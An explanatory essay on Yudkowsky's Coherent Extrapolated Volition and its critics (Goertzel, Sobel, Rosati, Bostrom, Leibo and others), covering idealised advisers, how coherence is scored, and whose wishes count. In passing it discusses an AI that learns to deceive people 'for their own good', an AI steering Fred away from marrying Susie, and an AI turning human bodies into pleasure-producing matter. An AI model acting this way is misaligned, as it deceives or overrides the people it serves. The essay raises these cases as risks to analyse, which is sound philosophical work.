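CEV as Yudkowsky described it would treat the disagreement between these two Freds as spread and leave the decision to Fred, rather than average them. That is a good answer for an even split, but the problem returns when the split is uneven. The AI might act if 95% of the future Freds regretted the marriage and hold back if only 60% did, and somebody has to set the threshold between those figures. Goertzel accepted adjustable settings in his own proposal, but he found them more disturbing in CEV because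 there they would determine what a person's own wishes are.

Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who knows that she will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and being married if she doesn't. The AI could predict both reactions perfectly and still have no stable standard for saying which life is better for her. CEV would class her wish as muddled and give it little weight.

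Goertzel had doubts even about correcting factual mistakes. People adapt their goals to their false beliefs, and it is hard to tell how they would react to the truth. A woman might spend twenty years caring for her father because she believes he gave up his career for her. If she learned that he was fired, she might be furious, or relieved, or find that it no longer mattered. Her reaction would also depend on how the people around her reacted, which makes it even harder to predict. Goertzel therefore wanted to favour factual correctness without letting it override people's preferences and attitudes in every case.

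### Growing up without help

Goertzel described his remaining worry as more of an uneasy feeling. CEV builds a world on the projected result of human growth, which lets people skip the growing. In his view, part of being Fred is realising for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way. If an AI decides this for him and shapes his world to fit, Fred loses some of his humanity. Goertzel also suspected that a mind with all its irrationalities resolved might no longer be human in any subjective sense.

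The objection also has a practical side. The improved Fred is wise about Susie because the AI has modelled him with a different character, or with decades of experience that may include the failed marriage. The actual Fred gets the outcome but doesn't become wiser, so he is just as likely to propose to the next woman who reminds him of his mother, and the AI would have to keep intervening.

Samantha Atkins had asked Yudkowsky a similar question in 2004, which was why an AI outside humanity should fix humanity's problems when humanity could improve itself. Yudkowsky answered that he imagined CEV as temporary, "a breathing space to grow up". He guessed that people would want it to give civilisation emergency first aid without doing humanity's work or deciding its future. He also expected its role to shrink. People's decisions of the moment already carry some weight in their extrapolated volition,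 and as people grew wiser the two would stop conflicting, until their direct votes could decide.

The two men agreed that growth matters but differed about how to secure it. Goertzel wanted a system that would take people as they are and change as they changed. Yudkowsky expected extrapolated humanity to ask for restraint, but he deliberately left the rules that would make CEV a nice place to live out of the initial dynamic, because they were guesses and would be hard to remove. The initial dynamic would therefore not prevent extrapolated humanity from sparing people bad marriages if it decided that doing so was worth the lost lessons.

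The growth objection is strongest when the person making the mistake suffers most of the harm and can recover from it. Fred might well become a better man by killing Steve and regretting it for the rest of his life, but that is no reason to let him. Fred may also learn something from marrying Susie, but she may be hurt in the process.

### The philosophers' ideal advisers

Philosophers were arguing about idealised selves long before anyone proposed that an AI should consult one. They wanted to explain what makes something good *for* a particular person. It can't be whatever she wants, because she may want to drink a glass of bleach that she thinks is water. It also can't be whatever she would want if she were fully informed. Someone going to the cinema has good reason to look up when the film starts, but her fully informed self already knows and has no wish to look. Several philosophers therefore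 asked what the informed self would advise the uninformed one to do.

Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who used the name crazy88 trace this idea in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013). Henry Sidgwick considered a version in 1874, in which a man's good is what he would desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. For John Rawls, in 1971, it was the plan someone would choose after carefully reflecting on what it would be like to carry it out. John Harsanyi added in 1982 that the person should reason with the greatest possible care and be in a suitable state of mind. In 1986 Peter Railton gave the version closest to an adviser. If $A^{+}$ is person $A$ with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning, then roughly

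$$x \text{ is good for } A \iff A^{+} \text{ would want } A \text{ to want } x$$

Muehlhauser and crazy88 call CEV applied to one person Personal CEV. It resembles Railton's theory, but it changes the person's character as well as their information. An AI running CEV may also act on the answer, whereas Railton's theory only describes what would be good for Fred and leaves him to live his life.

Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011) limits how far the ideal self may depart from the actual one. It argues that my informed self cannot want me to want something that would be irrational for me to want. Whether a desire would be rational for me depends on how I could rationally come to have it. My informed self can therefore reasonably want me to want only what it could give me good reason to want, which depends on what it could reliably convey to me. On this view,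 Fred's far-future self could not reasonably want him to share its inexplicable passion for cheesecake. CEV would only give that passion less weight for its distance from the present Fred, and might still act on it if the prediction were firm enough.

### Comparing lives nobody can live together

Sobel, who used the sweetheart case to motivate idealisation, had argued fifteen years earlier in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that idealising people by giving them full information was "unworkable". He argued that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave them unable to experience another without bias. For example, after forty years in a convent, a nun may be unable to feel what a nightclub owner loves about his work, and he may be just as unable to appreciate convent life.

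Muehlhauser and crazy88 report that, in the repair Sobel thinks most plausible, the ideal self lives each possible life in turn and forgets it before starting the next, so that no life affects how she experiences another. At the end she regains all the memories. Sobel replies that suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, so someone who remembers thousands of lives may misjudge every one of them. The process might also drive the ideal self insane. Stipulating that she stays sane doesn't help much, because perhaps anyone similar enough to the actual person to speak for her would go insane.

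He also objects that a person's outlook changes over time, so there will be many ideal selves giving different advice. Picking one would be arbitrary, and combining them requires a way to trade off one self's preferences against another's. His other objection is that the ideal self might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. People might feel this way about their own lives after severe brain damage, because they are comparing them with their lives before it.

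Muehlhauser and crazy88 think CEV can escape most of these objections because personal CEV only has to help an AI learn what people value, accurately enough to decide what kind of superintelligence to create, whereas a theory of what a person's good *is* has to give a plausible answer in every case. They suggest doing this with a parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and some of them vote and trade with one another. The versions can then reach a decision even though they disagree, and none of them needs amnesia, because no single version has to live all the lives. They think this avoids at least three of Sobel's four objections, but concede that the fourth, about being better off dead, plausibly still applies.

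The parliament's answer to disagreement is weaker than this count suggests. Its decision depends on who gets a seat and how the votes count, so Goertzel's complaint about adjustable settings applies again. Muehlhauser and crazy88 themselves warn that if most of a person's possible lives would drive them mad, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". They also admit that no member will have experienced all the lives under discussion, but think this may be tolerable if the members together know enough to produce a good result.

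Their distinction between defining a person's good and estimating it also requires something for the AI to estimate beyond the extrapolated self's answer. Yudkowsky sometimes wrote as if there were no such thing. He said that all he could do about the question of what to care about was take the answer his extrapolated self would give and "call it the right answer". If that answer is the standard, then doubts about what an ideal self would say are doubts about the standard itself.

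If a person's extrapolated selves disagree, an AI following CEV can also treat the question as unsettled and do nothing. A philosopher who defines a person's good as whatever her ideal self would choose can't so easily leave the question open, because some lives are surely better for her than others even when her ideal selves disagree. The option of doing nothing does more to answer Sobel's objection to CEV than the parliament does.

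Sobel's premise about experience can also be disputed. Someone addicted to heroin may feel that taking it is a wonderful idea, but few people would want that feeling to count in heroin's favour. An AI could judge a future experience by the person's present values, without adopting the values the experience would give them. But the nun and the nightclub owner are not obviously like addicts, and a rule that ignored everything they had learned from their lives would discard knowledge as well as bias.

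The worry that an ideal self would judge Fred better off dead may be easier to answer. People feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains, so an ideal self who compared Fred's life with its own would see an enormous loss. The AI could correct for this by having the ideal self judge what Fred's life is like for Fred. Even if the ideal self pitied him, improving his life would be a more obvious remedy than killing him. The AI would have some idea how to do that, since it would already have worked out what an improved Fred would be like.

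### Whether an improved Fred would care about Fred's concerns

Connie Rosati doubted that a fully informed self has any authority over the actual one. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article of that year, explains that one of her two main arguments starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) describes Rosati's related argument that full-information theories can't properly address what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu replies by treating a person's ideals as part of her motivation.

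CEV already does something similar when it counts Fred's wish to be free of hatred against his decision to kill Steve. This answers Rosati's point about ideals, but it also causes the problem with Susie, because Fred's ideal of a life without lust gives the AI its reason to consult a version of him who doesn't want to marry her. Rosati's objection is a reason to give more weight to Fred's ideals, while Goertzel's is a reason to give more weight to his actual decisions, and no single weighting will satisfy both in every case.

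The other half of Rosati's worry grows as the idealisation becomes more ambitious. Arbital's version gives the extrapolated person all of the AI's knowledge and speed of thought. Suppose Fred spends his weekends restoring old motorcycles. A Fred with the knowledge and speed of a superintelligence might find motorcycles about as interesting as most adults find a rattle. Railton's formula is right to focus on what this idealised Fred would want for the actual Fred, who loves motorcycles. If the idealised Fred were kind, he would want the actual Fred to have more room for his motorcycles, but knowing more wouldn't make him kind. The 2004 version has some protection because it also extrapolates people's wish to be better, and most people who want to improve presumably hope to have more patience with simple pleasures.

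### Moral rightness and moral permissibility

If even an improved self can lack authority, an AI could look for a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers telling the AI to do whatever is morally right and relying on its superior intelligence to work out what that is. The programmers would then not have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate and how far. The AI would also refuse to do something terrible even if extrapolated humanity wanted it.

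Nobody knows what would happen if an AI were told to do what is morally right, or even whether that instruction has a definite meaning. Philosophers have disagreed about moral rightness since antiquity, and there may be no moral facts for the AI to find. If there are, people may not like the consequences. For example, if the right action is always the one that produces the most pleasure, the AI might convert all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever structure produces pleasure most efficiently.

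Bostrom's milder alternative is to have the AI follow humanity's CEV within the limits of what is morally permissible, and shut itself down in a controlled way if permissibility turns out to be a meaningless or badly confused idea. This leaves more room for human wishes, though how much more depends on which moral theory is true. If only the best possible action is permissible, the instruction is equivalent to telling the AI to do what is morally best. Bostrom imagines humanity keeping the Milky Way while the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximise pleasure. Under a strict enough moral theory, even this would be impermissible. He was inclined to prefer keeping the galaxy, and recognised that this meant he did not want morality to take priority unconditionally.

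Yudkowsky thought CEV already left room for moral truth. An extrapolated person can consider moral arguments, so if there is an argument that any open-minded human would have to accept, CEV will reach its conclusion. He didn't expect to find one. An AI devoted to moral rightness would therefore differ from CEV only where a moral truth fails to persuade people even after extrapolation. It would then impose on them a principle that even their idealised selves reject. Anyone who dislikes the AI overruling Fred in the name of a better Fred should find this harder to accept, since no version of Fred would agree.

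### A floor beneath volition

The 2026 paper *Position* objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", since what counts as correct is still what humanity would want. It proposes a more modest external standard, a floor that no actual or extrapolated wish can override. The AI aims at competence, meaning that it tracks reality well enough to solve the user's problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, people's values may differ and the AI should adapt to them.

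The difference from CEV is clearest in the case of well-meant lies. A patient who overestimates a treatment may take it more reliably, and a runner who overestimates her ability may keep training for the marathon. An AI that optimises only for results would learn to deceive people for their own good, which *Position* calls the mirror image of flattering them for their approval. *Position* therefore makes honesty a constraint, so the AI never weighs a lie against its benefits. The AI can still choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest doctor would.

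| Goal for the AI | If extrapolated humanity approves of well-meant lies |
|---|---|
| CEV | It may lie |
| Moral rightness | It lies only if lying is the right thing to do |
| CEV within moral permissibility | It may lie if lying is permissible |
| The floor in *Position* | It does not lie |

*Position* defends the floor by saying that each part can be checked against something other than popular opinion. Forecasting scores can test accuracy, and results can test competence. Auditors can compare an AI's stated confidence with its internal probabilities and check whether officials apply rules predictably. The paper grants that choosing these benchmarks reflects a particular tradition, but argues that the benchmarks don't change with a population's preferences.

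Being measurable doesn't make something worth requiring, though. *Position* says that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules are preconditions for almost any set of goals, much like the "primary goods" that Rawls thought people need whatever their plans. Its own examples show that honesty isn't always one, since the patient and the runner do better with an illusion. The reason to forbid those lies must be partly moral, so forbidding them writes one of the designers' own values into the AI. Yudkowsky refused to add even a bill of rights to CEV because he expected to get some of the rights wrong. A constraint on methods leaves out much less than a complete list of goals would, and *Position* calls for developers to publish their minimum requirements and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge them. If those challenges can change the requirements, however,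 the final decision still depends on human judgement.

The floor would stop the AI from inventing a scandal about Susie to put Fred off, even if a wiser Fred would have thanked it for the lie. It could tell him about his mother if he asked. *Position* leaves a wide range of choices to people's own values, and Fred's reasons for marrying would probably fall within that range, so an assistant built this way would help him plan the wedding. But honesty and lawfulness would not by themselves stop a more powerful AI from keeping him and Susie apart, as long as it broke no law and told Fred exactly what it was doing.

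## How many people's wishes are combined, and whether they would agree

CEV considers the extrapolated wishes of billions of people and lets the AI act only where those wishes agree. The proposal therefore needs a way to measure agreement. It also needs people to agree on something, and several critics doubt that they would.

### What counts as agreement

Yudkowsky uses "coherence" to mean strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions. The volitions must be clear and predictable on the matter in question, and must not face strong disagreement. Coherence rises as more people actively agree, and as they hold the wish with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, although muddled opposition lowers it less. He calls everything the AI does on behalf of coherent wishes "influence".

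This is not a majority vote. In his example, a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. He gave no formula, so the calculation below is a toy that only illustrates the idea. It scores strength and clarity from 0 to 1 and gives each group a weight:

$$\text{weight} = \text{share} \times \text{strength} \times \text{clarity}$$

| Group | Share | Strength | Clarity | Weight |
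|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, muddled majority | 60% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Strong, clear minority | 10% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.09 |

The minority wins, and the other 30% have no opinion. But if the AI scored the majority's clarity at 0.75 instead of 0.5, the two sides would tie, and at 0.8 the majority would win with a score of 0.096. Yudkowsky explained muddle through examples and never said how to score it, so even complete information about these people would not determine which side wins.

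The strength of a wish is harder to score, because the AI has to compare it between people. A woman who cries over every stray cat and a monk who has calmly refused for fifty years to harm any creature may care equally about animals. Counting settled convictions as well as emotion would keep the AI from underrating how much the monk cares, but it would then need a way to weigh one against the other.

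Arbital refers to Bostrom's parliament, described earlier as a way to settle disagreements among one person's possible selves. Each delegate has limited influence and can use a large part of it on one decision. The AI could then judge how strongly a delegate cares about an issue by what the delegate gives up elsewhere, so a delegate who cares intensely about everything would gain no advantage. Arbital expects that counting strength of feeling would protect animals. Few people would gain much from hurting them in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objected should be decisive. The result also depends on what the delegates get if they fail to agree. This matters a great deal for minorities, and the next section covers it.

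Yudkowsky doesn't apply this account of coherence consistently in the 2004 essay. When discussing whether CEV might one day give more weight to wise and kind people, he wrote that a majority vote of extrapolated volitions would still have to decide how to judge wisdom and kindness. He may have meant "majority" loosely, as whichever side prevails. But a literal majority vote would let the 60% prevail, which contradicts his own example.

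### Stopping something and bringing it about

Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to counter coherence than to create it. The toy calculation can include this by letting the AI act on a wish only when the support *S* is at least *k* times the opposition *O*:

$$S \ge k\,O$$

With $k = 2$, the majority has a weight of 0.06 but needs 0.18 to get its way, and the minority has 0.09 but needs 0.12. Each side can block the other, so the AI leaves the matter alone. Under a rule like this, a strong minority can block other people's wishes much more easily than it can get its own.

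Positive instructions need more consensus than warnings, just as they need more predictability, because they usually close off more of the future. Yudkowsky attached no numbers to this. Elsewhere in the essay, though, he counts a programmer's freedom to choose among three versions of CEV as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, which is the base-2 logarithm of 3. The same measure works for wishes. If a wish leaves open a fraction *f* of the futures that might otherwise have happened, weighted by their probability, then its influence in bits is

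$$I = \log_2 \frac{1}{f}$$

If a thousand futures are equally likely, forbidding one takes about 0.0014 bits of influence, because 999 remain. Bringing one about rules out the other 999 and takes about 10 bits, almost 7,000 times as much. It is therefore reasonable to ask for more agreement before bringing about a particular future than before forbidding one.

But preventing something can also take a lot of influence. Yudkowsky lists growing old and weak among the background rules of present life, and would prefer the opposite. If people would age in 999 of the thousand futures, abolishing ageing takes the same 10 bits as picking a single future, even though most people would describe it as preventing a harm. To tell how much consensus it needs, the AI therefore has to work out what would happen without its help, and can't rely on whether people say "stop this" or "do this".

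### Why the rules lasted two days

Yudkowsky came to doubt these rules so quickly because he realised he had confused two questions: what would make CEV pleasant to live under, and how the initial dynamic should let humanity replace it. Rules that demand broad consensus before anything happens may suit the first purpose. For the second, he thought a sufficiently strong win might require rewriting the initial dynamic entirely, instead of producing something like a political compromise.

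The toy rule shows why. If everyone has an opinion and all opinions are equally strong and clear, the share of humanity that must favour a change is

$$s = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

That is 67% when $k$ is 2, 90% when it is 9, and 99% when it is 99. A high $k$ makes it hard for the AI to steer people somewhere they don't want to go. It also preserves the programmers' first attempt, mistakes included, even if 98% of humanity would replace it.

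Yudkowsky was especially worried about building in a requirement to compromise. He wanted people to have to compromise when they write rules, but not when they write the rules for making rules. A requirement to compromise is a rule for making rules, and people can hardly ever remove it if they must first compromise on how to do so. He thought the initial dynamic shouldn't begin with a step that nobody could reverse, so he reclassified the rules about coherence and influence as guesses about what a good world would contain. Extrapolated humanity could then adopt them for itself.

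This makes it easier to correct the programmers' mistakes, but it relaxes the demand for consensus where consensus matters most, because whoever replaces the initial dynamic settles how all later decisions are made. He never said how strong a "sufficiently strong" win would have to be.

### Reasons to expect agreement

Readers often asked Yudkowsky how CEV would force people's volitions to cohere. He answered that it wouldn't, but gave several reasons why many of them might cohere anyway. Some people disagree only because they have guessed differently about simple facts, and they would stop if they knew more. Others have reasoned badly about a problem and would find a better solution if they could think faster. Other disagreements come from impulses that would matter less if people were who they wish they were, or from decisions people wouldn't want their volition to include.

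He also argued that kind wishes add up while hatreds cancel out. In his examples, Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other like the photons in a laser.

The toy calculation gives the same result in a simple case. Suppose two peoples of equal size want equally strongly to drive each other out. Support for each expulsion matches the opposition to it, so the AI carries out neither. Both peoples also want their children to be safe. If few on either side object to the other side's children being safe, the AI acts on that wish. The cancellation depends on the two peoples being about the same size. A small group that almost everyone hates can offset little of the support for expelling it. This is one reason for the worry about an agreed majority, which the next section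 discusses.

Kind wishes can also conflict as much as hateful ones, even when they are clear and apply to everyone. A missionary who loves everyone may want them all baptised, while a humanist who loves everyone may want to free them all from religion.

Learning more can end agreements as well as disagreements. Two families who farm in the same valley may both support a dam because each believes it will water its own fields. When they learn that the water will reach only one farm, they stop agreeing. Yudkowsky's list mentions disagreements caused by ignorance but not agreements that depend on it, and nobody has counted how many there are of each.

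### Reasons to expect disagreement

Goertzel and Pitt saw no strong reason to believe that humanity's extrapolated wishes would converge. People may share biological goals inherited from their ancestors, but even people of equal intelligence can differ considerably in their ethics, because they may have started from different childhood assumptions about how to treat others and have had their experiences in a different order.

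Maria's wishes about her brother's fraud depended on the order in which the AI improved her. If order can matter that much for one person, two people may consider all the same facts and arguments and still disagree permanently. CEV partly addresses this by extrapolating people as they grow up together. Talking to one another for long enough may undo some of the effects of their different histories, but they may also form factions.

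Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, object to the search for agreement itself in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They see CEV as perhaps the most perfect expression of the idea that humanity has a hidden shared goal which AI must help it discover. On that view, all moral disagreement comes from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that people's best selves would reject. Leibo and colleagues think societies contain disagreements about core values that argument cannot resolve. Laws, courts, legislatures and informal norms let people live together despite those disagreements, so Leibo and colleagues would rather maintain these institutions than search for a common goal.

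Leibo and colleagues illustrate the hidden-goal view with a story from the 2004 essay. Al-Qaeda programmers are about to build a superintelligence and fear their own mistakes. They ask what they would advise an atheist American Jew to do in their position, decide that he should extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, and conclude that they should do the same. In Leibo and colleagues' reading, the fundamentalists and the atheist discover that they share a single extrapolated volition. In the essay, however, the two sides agree only on the procedure. The terrorists accept it because they expect that extrapolating far enough will bring everyone to Islam, and Yudkowsky does not expect this. Enemies could therefore agree to run CEV for the reason in the story and still dislike the result.

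Leibo and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty, drawing on the political theorist Michael Walzer. They argue that people have the morality of their own culture, rather than a core morality shared by everyone with local customs added on top. People may therefore feel a breach of their culture's most local rules as strongly as a breach of rules that every culture has. Someone may be as horrified by the wrong burial rite as by theft. If so, the AI can't use the strength of people's present feelings to find what humanity has in common. CEV would have to predict that the horror about the rite would fade with knowledge and reflection, but the horror might not fade.

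They also deny that all people accept one correct way of reasoning. Many communities, for example, refuse to base present decisions on long chains of hypotheticals, partly because such chains can conceal self-serving motives. This undermines the hope that people would agree more if they thought faster, because the AI must first decide what counts as thinking well. The 2004 essay proposes that the AI start with each person's own standards and improve them step by step. But people who start with different standards may accept different arguments at every later step.

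*Positive Alignment*, the 2026 paper on AI for human flourishing, also expects moral disagreement to persist. It notes that some cultures explicitly denounce even values such as free thinking, physical safety and a preference for scientific inquiry over authority. Governments already want different things from AI. Chinese law requires generative AI to align with core socialist values as the Communist Party sets them, while a liberal approach would protect freedom of choice without endorsing one conception of the good life. The paper recommends "designing for disagreement". Communities would customise and keep adapting their own systems, and oversight would come from many legitimate centres.

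These critics describe people as they are now or have been, while CEV depends on what people would want if they knew far more and had grown up further. The critics are right that nobody can assume the disagreements would go away, but their evidence doesn't establish that the disagreements would remain. Yudkowsky didn't claim to know whether they would.

### What evidence about real people can show

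Research across cultures gives some support to both sides. *Positive Alignment* cites studies in which people from different cultures often recognise wisdom by a reflective attitude and an awareness of other people's feelings. This is encouraging for CEV, because the AI would use each person's idea of wisdom to decide how to improve that person. If those ideas are similar, people would at least start out in similar directions. Studies of flourishing in several countries find common patterns, such as the importance of social connection, but also trade-offs that vary with circumstances. Two people may both value family and independence and still disagree about whether a daughter should turn down a job abroad to look after her parents.

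Moral philosophers spend their careers considering arguments that most people never hear, yet after more than 2,500 years of debate they have not converged on one account of a good life. *Positive Alignment* sorts their accounts into four families. Some philosophers equate a good life with happiness and others with getting what one wants. A third group lists things that are good for people whether or not they want them, and a fourth bases a good life on virtue and the excellent use of human capacities.

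This is evidence against quick convergence, but weaker evidence than 2,500 years of debate suggests. Each philosopher starts again and has only a few decades to think, whereas an AI could extrapolate one mind through centuries of thought. Philosophers also build careers on finding fault with one another's theories. Finally, CEV needs agreement about what to do more than about why, and people with different theories can want the same action. Supporters of all four families of theories can condemn letting a child starve, even if they disagree about what the child loses.

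Deliberative polling comes closer to CEV's question about ordinary people. Researchers survey a sample of citizens, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. The results are easy to misread, because opinion can move a long way without people agreeing any more than before. Suppose that support for some policy rises from 40% to 60%. If *p* is the share in favour, the chance that two people picked at random disagree is

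$$D = 2p(1-p)$$

The chance of disagreement is 48% both before and after the discussion. The majority view has changed, but the group is as divided as before. If support had risen to 80%, the chance of disagreement would have fallen to 32%.

Even a real fall in disagreement may not mean that people's values have moved closer. In a forum discussion of *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, one participant suggested that social reality gives "convergence for cheap", and another replied that it produces convergence of behaviour, not necessarily of values. People who have to share a room for a weekend may learn to be polite and to propose things that everyone can accept. Asking them privately some months later would help to show whether they had changed their minds or were just being polite. The difference matters a great deal for CEV because a superintelligence could remove many of the pressures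 that make people accommodate one another. For example, neighbours who tolerate each other because neither can afford to move may want very different worlds.

Experiments of this kind cannot show what far stronger idealisation would do. Participants learn some facts and think for a few days, but their characters stay the same. CEV is about what people would want if they had matured for decades, perhaps knew almost everything and had become more like the people they wish to be. Disagreements could shrink during the first weekend and widen again over the next fifty years, once people had corrected their factual mistakes and found that their values differed. They could also widen first and shrink later. A poll can refute the claim that a little information always brings people together, or the claim that it never does, but it provides very little evidence about whether people would agree at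 the end of the process.

An AI could only predict the longer process of reflection, and its predictions might show agreement that the people themselves lack. *Positive Alignment* reports that state-of-the-art language models are far more homogeneous than human populations. Such a model might predict similar opinions for a Nigerian bishop and a Norwegian physicist after a century of reflection because it makes everyone sound similar. Its builders would need to check that it could reproduce the disagreements people have today before trusting any coherence it found.

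### Acting without full agreement

CEV doesn't need people to agree about everything. In Arbital's example, people coherently want not to be eaten by paperclip maximisers but vary widely in their preferences for pizza toppings. The AI should protect them from the paperclip maximisers and not interfere with their choice of toppings. If two people want juice and the AI can bring only one kind, it should look for a kind that isn't poisonous and that both would like. Failing that, it can look for one that the first person likes and the second doesn't much mind, and flip a coin or do something similar to decide whose preference wins. Arbital finds it implausible that there is no way to help a large group of people, since one could at least feed those who are starving.

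Yudkowsky had similarly modest ambitions for the first stage. If people want only a limited set of emergency measures, the AI may not need a detailed picture of anyone. It might be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of humanity agreeing on some proposition, and he thought this might be enough to write a successor to the initial dynamic. A population can be easier to predict than a person. If the true figure were 80%, an AI could reach that precision by correctly extrapolating a random sample of about 2,700 people. But if the AI were wrong about what a year of reflection does to people, it would make the same mistake about everyone in the sample, and a larger sample wouldn't help.

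Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argues that a shared goal structure requires outcomes that satisfy everyone involved, even if people haven't resolved all their disagreements. Whether such outcomes exist depends on resources. Two people who each want at least one apple have no conflict if there are two apples, but conflict may be inevitable if there is only one. He concludes that nobody can properly analyse an AI's goals without knowing what physical resources it will have.

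Abundance removes disputes about who gets what, but some wishes are about how other people live. A man who wants no one anywhere to blaspheme will object to every blasphemer, however rich they all become. Two cities that each want to be the greatest in the world can't both succeed. How far Sarma's argument helps therefore depends on how many such wishes survive extrapolation.

Even a wish that everyone shares may not settle what to do, because people can disagree about how much to give up for it. Leibo and colleagues discuss the goal of preventing AI from killing every human. Pursuing this goal takes time and money that others would rather spend on caring for the sick or preventing dangerous concentrations of power, so it causes plenty of controversy, even though some people regard it as too obvious to be controversial. A superintelligence might have enough resources to make these sacrifices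 trivial, but that depends on how much there is to share.

The floor in *Position* rests on agreement about means, because agreement about ends would require someone to solve the whole extrapolation problem first. Unlike an apple, an accurate forecast isn't used up when one person uses it. But many other useful means are scarce. Two people with no goals in common may fight over the same piece of land because it is useful for almost any purpose.

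Leaving disputed matters alone also favours whoever is already doing well. Two villages might both claim a spring that one of them has fenced off. Their extrapolated wishes conflict, so the AI does nothing, and the village with the fence keeps the water. Leibo and colleagues observe that every decision about a shared AI system creates winners and losers, and this includes a decision not to intervene. They think a society has to keep its losers engaged as well as find a large enough group of winners. CEV could meet this concern if extrapolated people agreed on a fair way to settle disputes. Both villages might accept a court even though they will never agree about the spring. Yudkowsky listed a legislature and a constitution among CEV's possible outputs.

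### If humanity wants nothing coherent

Yudkowsky accepted that the AI might find nothing that humanity can be said to want. If so, it should report this instead of answering an easier question. He wanted the attempt to "fail visibly and safely", so a young Friendly AI that meets too much spread and muddle leaves the problem pending instead of guessing, and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way.

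Before turning to its second order of evaluation, the AI could vary how far it extrapolates, looking for a distance at which people's wishes cohere and don't conflict with vetoes from their further-extrapolated selves. Extrapolating further may produce more agreement, but Goertzel and Pitt doubted that wishes that converged would reflect human desires or needs in any way people could understand. People might agree only after they had changed so much that nobody alive today would recognise the agreed wishes as their own.

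Arbital is less willing to take a complete lack of coherence as a fact about humanity. It argues that if an algorithm found no coherent sense in which people want not to be eaten, we should suspect that the programmers had defined "volition" in a silly way and ask them to rethink it. That is sensible when the expected answer is obvious. On harder questions, programmers who feel sure that people agree might keep revising the definition until it shows agreement. Arbital also warns that a project that needed a dozen attempts would probably end up with the first definition whose flaws were hidden, rather than one without flaws.

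A safe failure also protects people only from this particular AI. If it shuts down because humanity can't agree about its future, it does nothing to stop the next project. Yudkowsky believed that other people were likely to build superintelligences carelessly, and that rising computing power made this easier every year. His programmers would therefore be under great pressure to find some coherence, at the time when it mattered most that they admit it if there was none.

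### Separate volitions for separate groups

Smaller groups might agree even if humanity as a whole doesn't. Sołoducha's *Analysis of the implications of the Moral Machine project* proposes changing CEV into a "coherent, extrapolated and clustered volition". It bases guidelines for the change on the results of the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The aim is a morality for autonomous machines that can earn what the sociologist Anthony Giddens calls active trust, which has to be won and kept.

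Clustering people by region can reveal coherence that humanity as a whole lacks, as an invented example shows. In the North, 80% of people would want cars to spare the young before the old, and in the South, 80% would want cars to ignore age. The two regions have the same population, and everyone's wish is equally strong and clear. Humanity as a whole is split 50 to 50, so the AI finds no coherence. Within each region the split is four to one, which passes the toy rule with $k = 2$. Northern cars could then follow one rule and southern cars the other.

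This result depends on how the AI groups people. If it had grouped the same people by age or religion, it might have found no agreement within any group. If it grouped them by their answer to the question, it would find perfect agreement in both groups, but only because of how it had sorted them. Yudkowsky insisted that CEV must not force coherence where none exists, and a careless choice of groups does force it. Groups that exist today may also break up under extrapolation. The deepest remaining division might be between individualists and collectivists, both of whom live in every country.

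Clustering suits cars because a car is in only one place at a time. It works less well for decisions that everyone has to share, such as what to do about the atmosphere or whether anyone may create new kinds of minds. Even separate regions need common rules about who may move between them and what each may do to its own members. Clustering therefore still leaves a question for all of humanity to settle, though perhaps an easier one, since people who could never agree on a single way of life might agree on borders and a right to leave.

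Yudkowsky gave a reason for not building such divisions in from the start. He was discussing an AI that would follow each person's volition separately, which is like putting each person in their own cluster. Separate individual processes could not redesign the system that connects them, so the programmers' choice of that system would be permanent. A collective process could still decide to hand its power over to individuals. The same reasoning applies to clusters. If people's extrapolated wishes do fall into groups, a single process could discover this and divide itself accordingly, but if programmers fixed the groups in advance, nobody could redraw the boundaries when people changed.

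## Whose wishes are counted, and what protects minorities

Before the process can begin, the programmers must choose the extrapolation base, the set of beings whose wishes the AI extrapolates. For CEV, this base contains every living human, each with equal weight. Extrapolated humanity may change it later.

### Why every living human

Yudkowsky wanted the programmers to have no larger say than anyone else, but someone will object to whatever they choose. His example is Dennis, who thinks it is only fair that he own the world. Yudkowsky invites everyone else to advise him about Dennis, but warns that he will delete the advisers' names before he reads their advice. Advisers therefore can't ask for the world for themselves and have to recommend a general policy, and hardly anyone would recommend giving the world to whoever claims it.

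Arbital adds a political argument for counting everyone's wishes. Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes instead of Bob's, and asks Carol for support. Carol has a reason to help only if she expects Alice's extrapolated wishes to be closer to her own than Bob's are. But if she cares about that, she would do better still to have her own wishes included. Arbital therefore calls counting everyone a Schelling point, an option people converge on because it stands out.

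### Advice to an opponent

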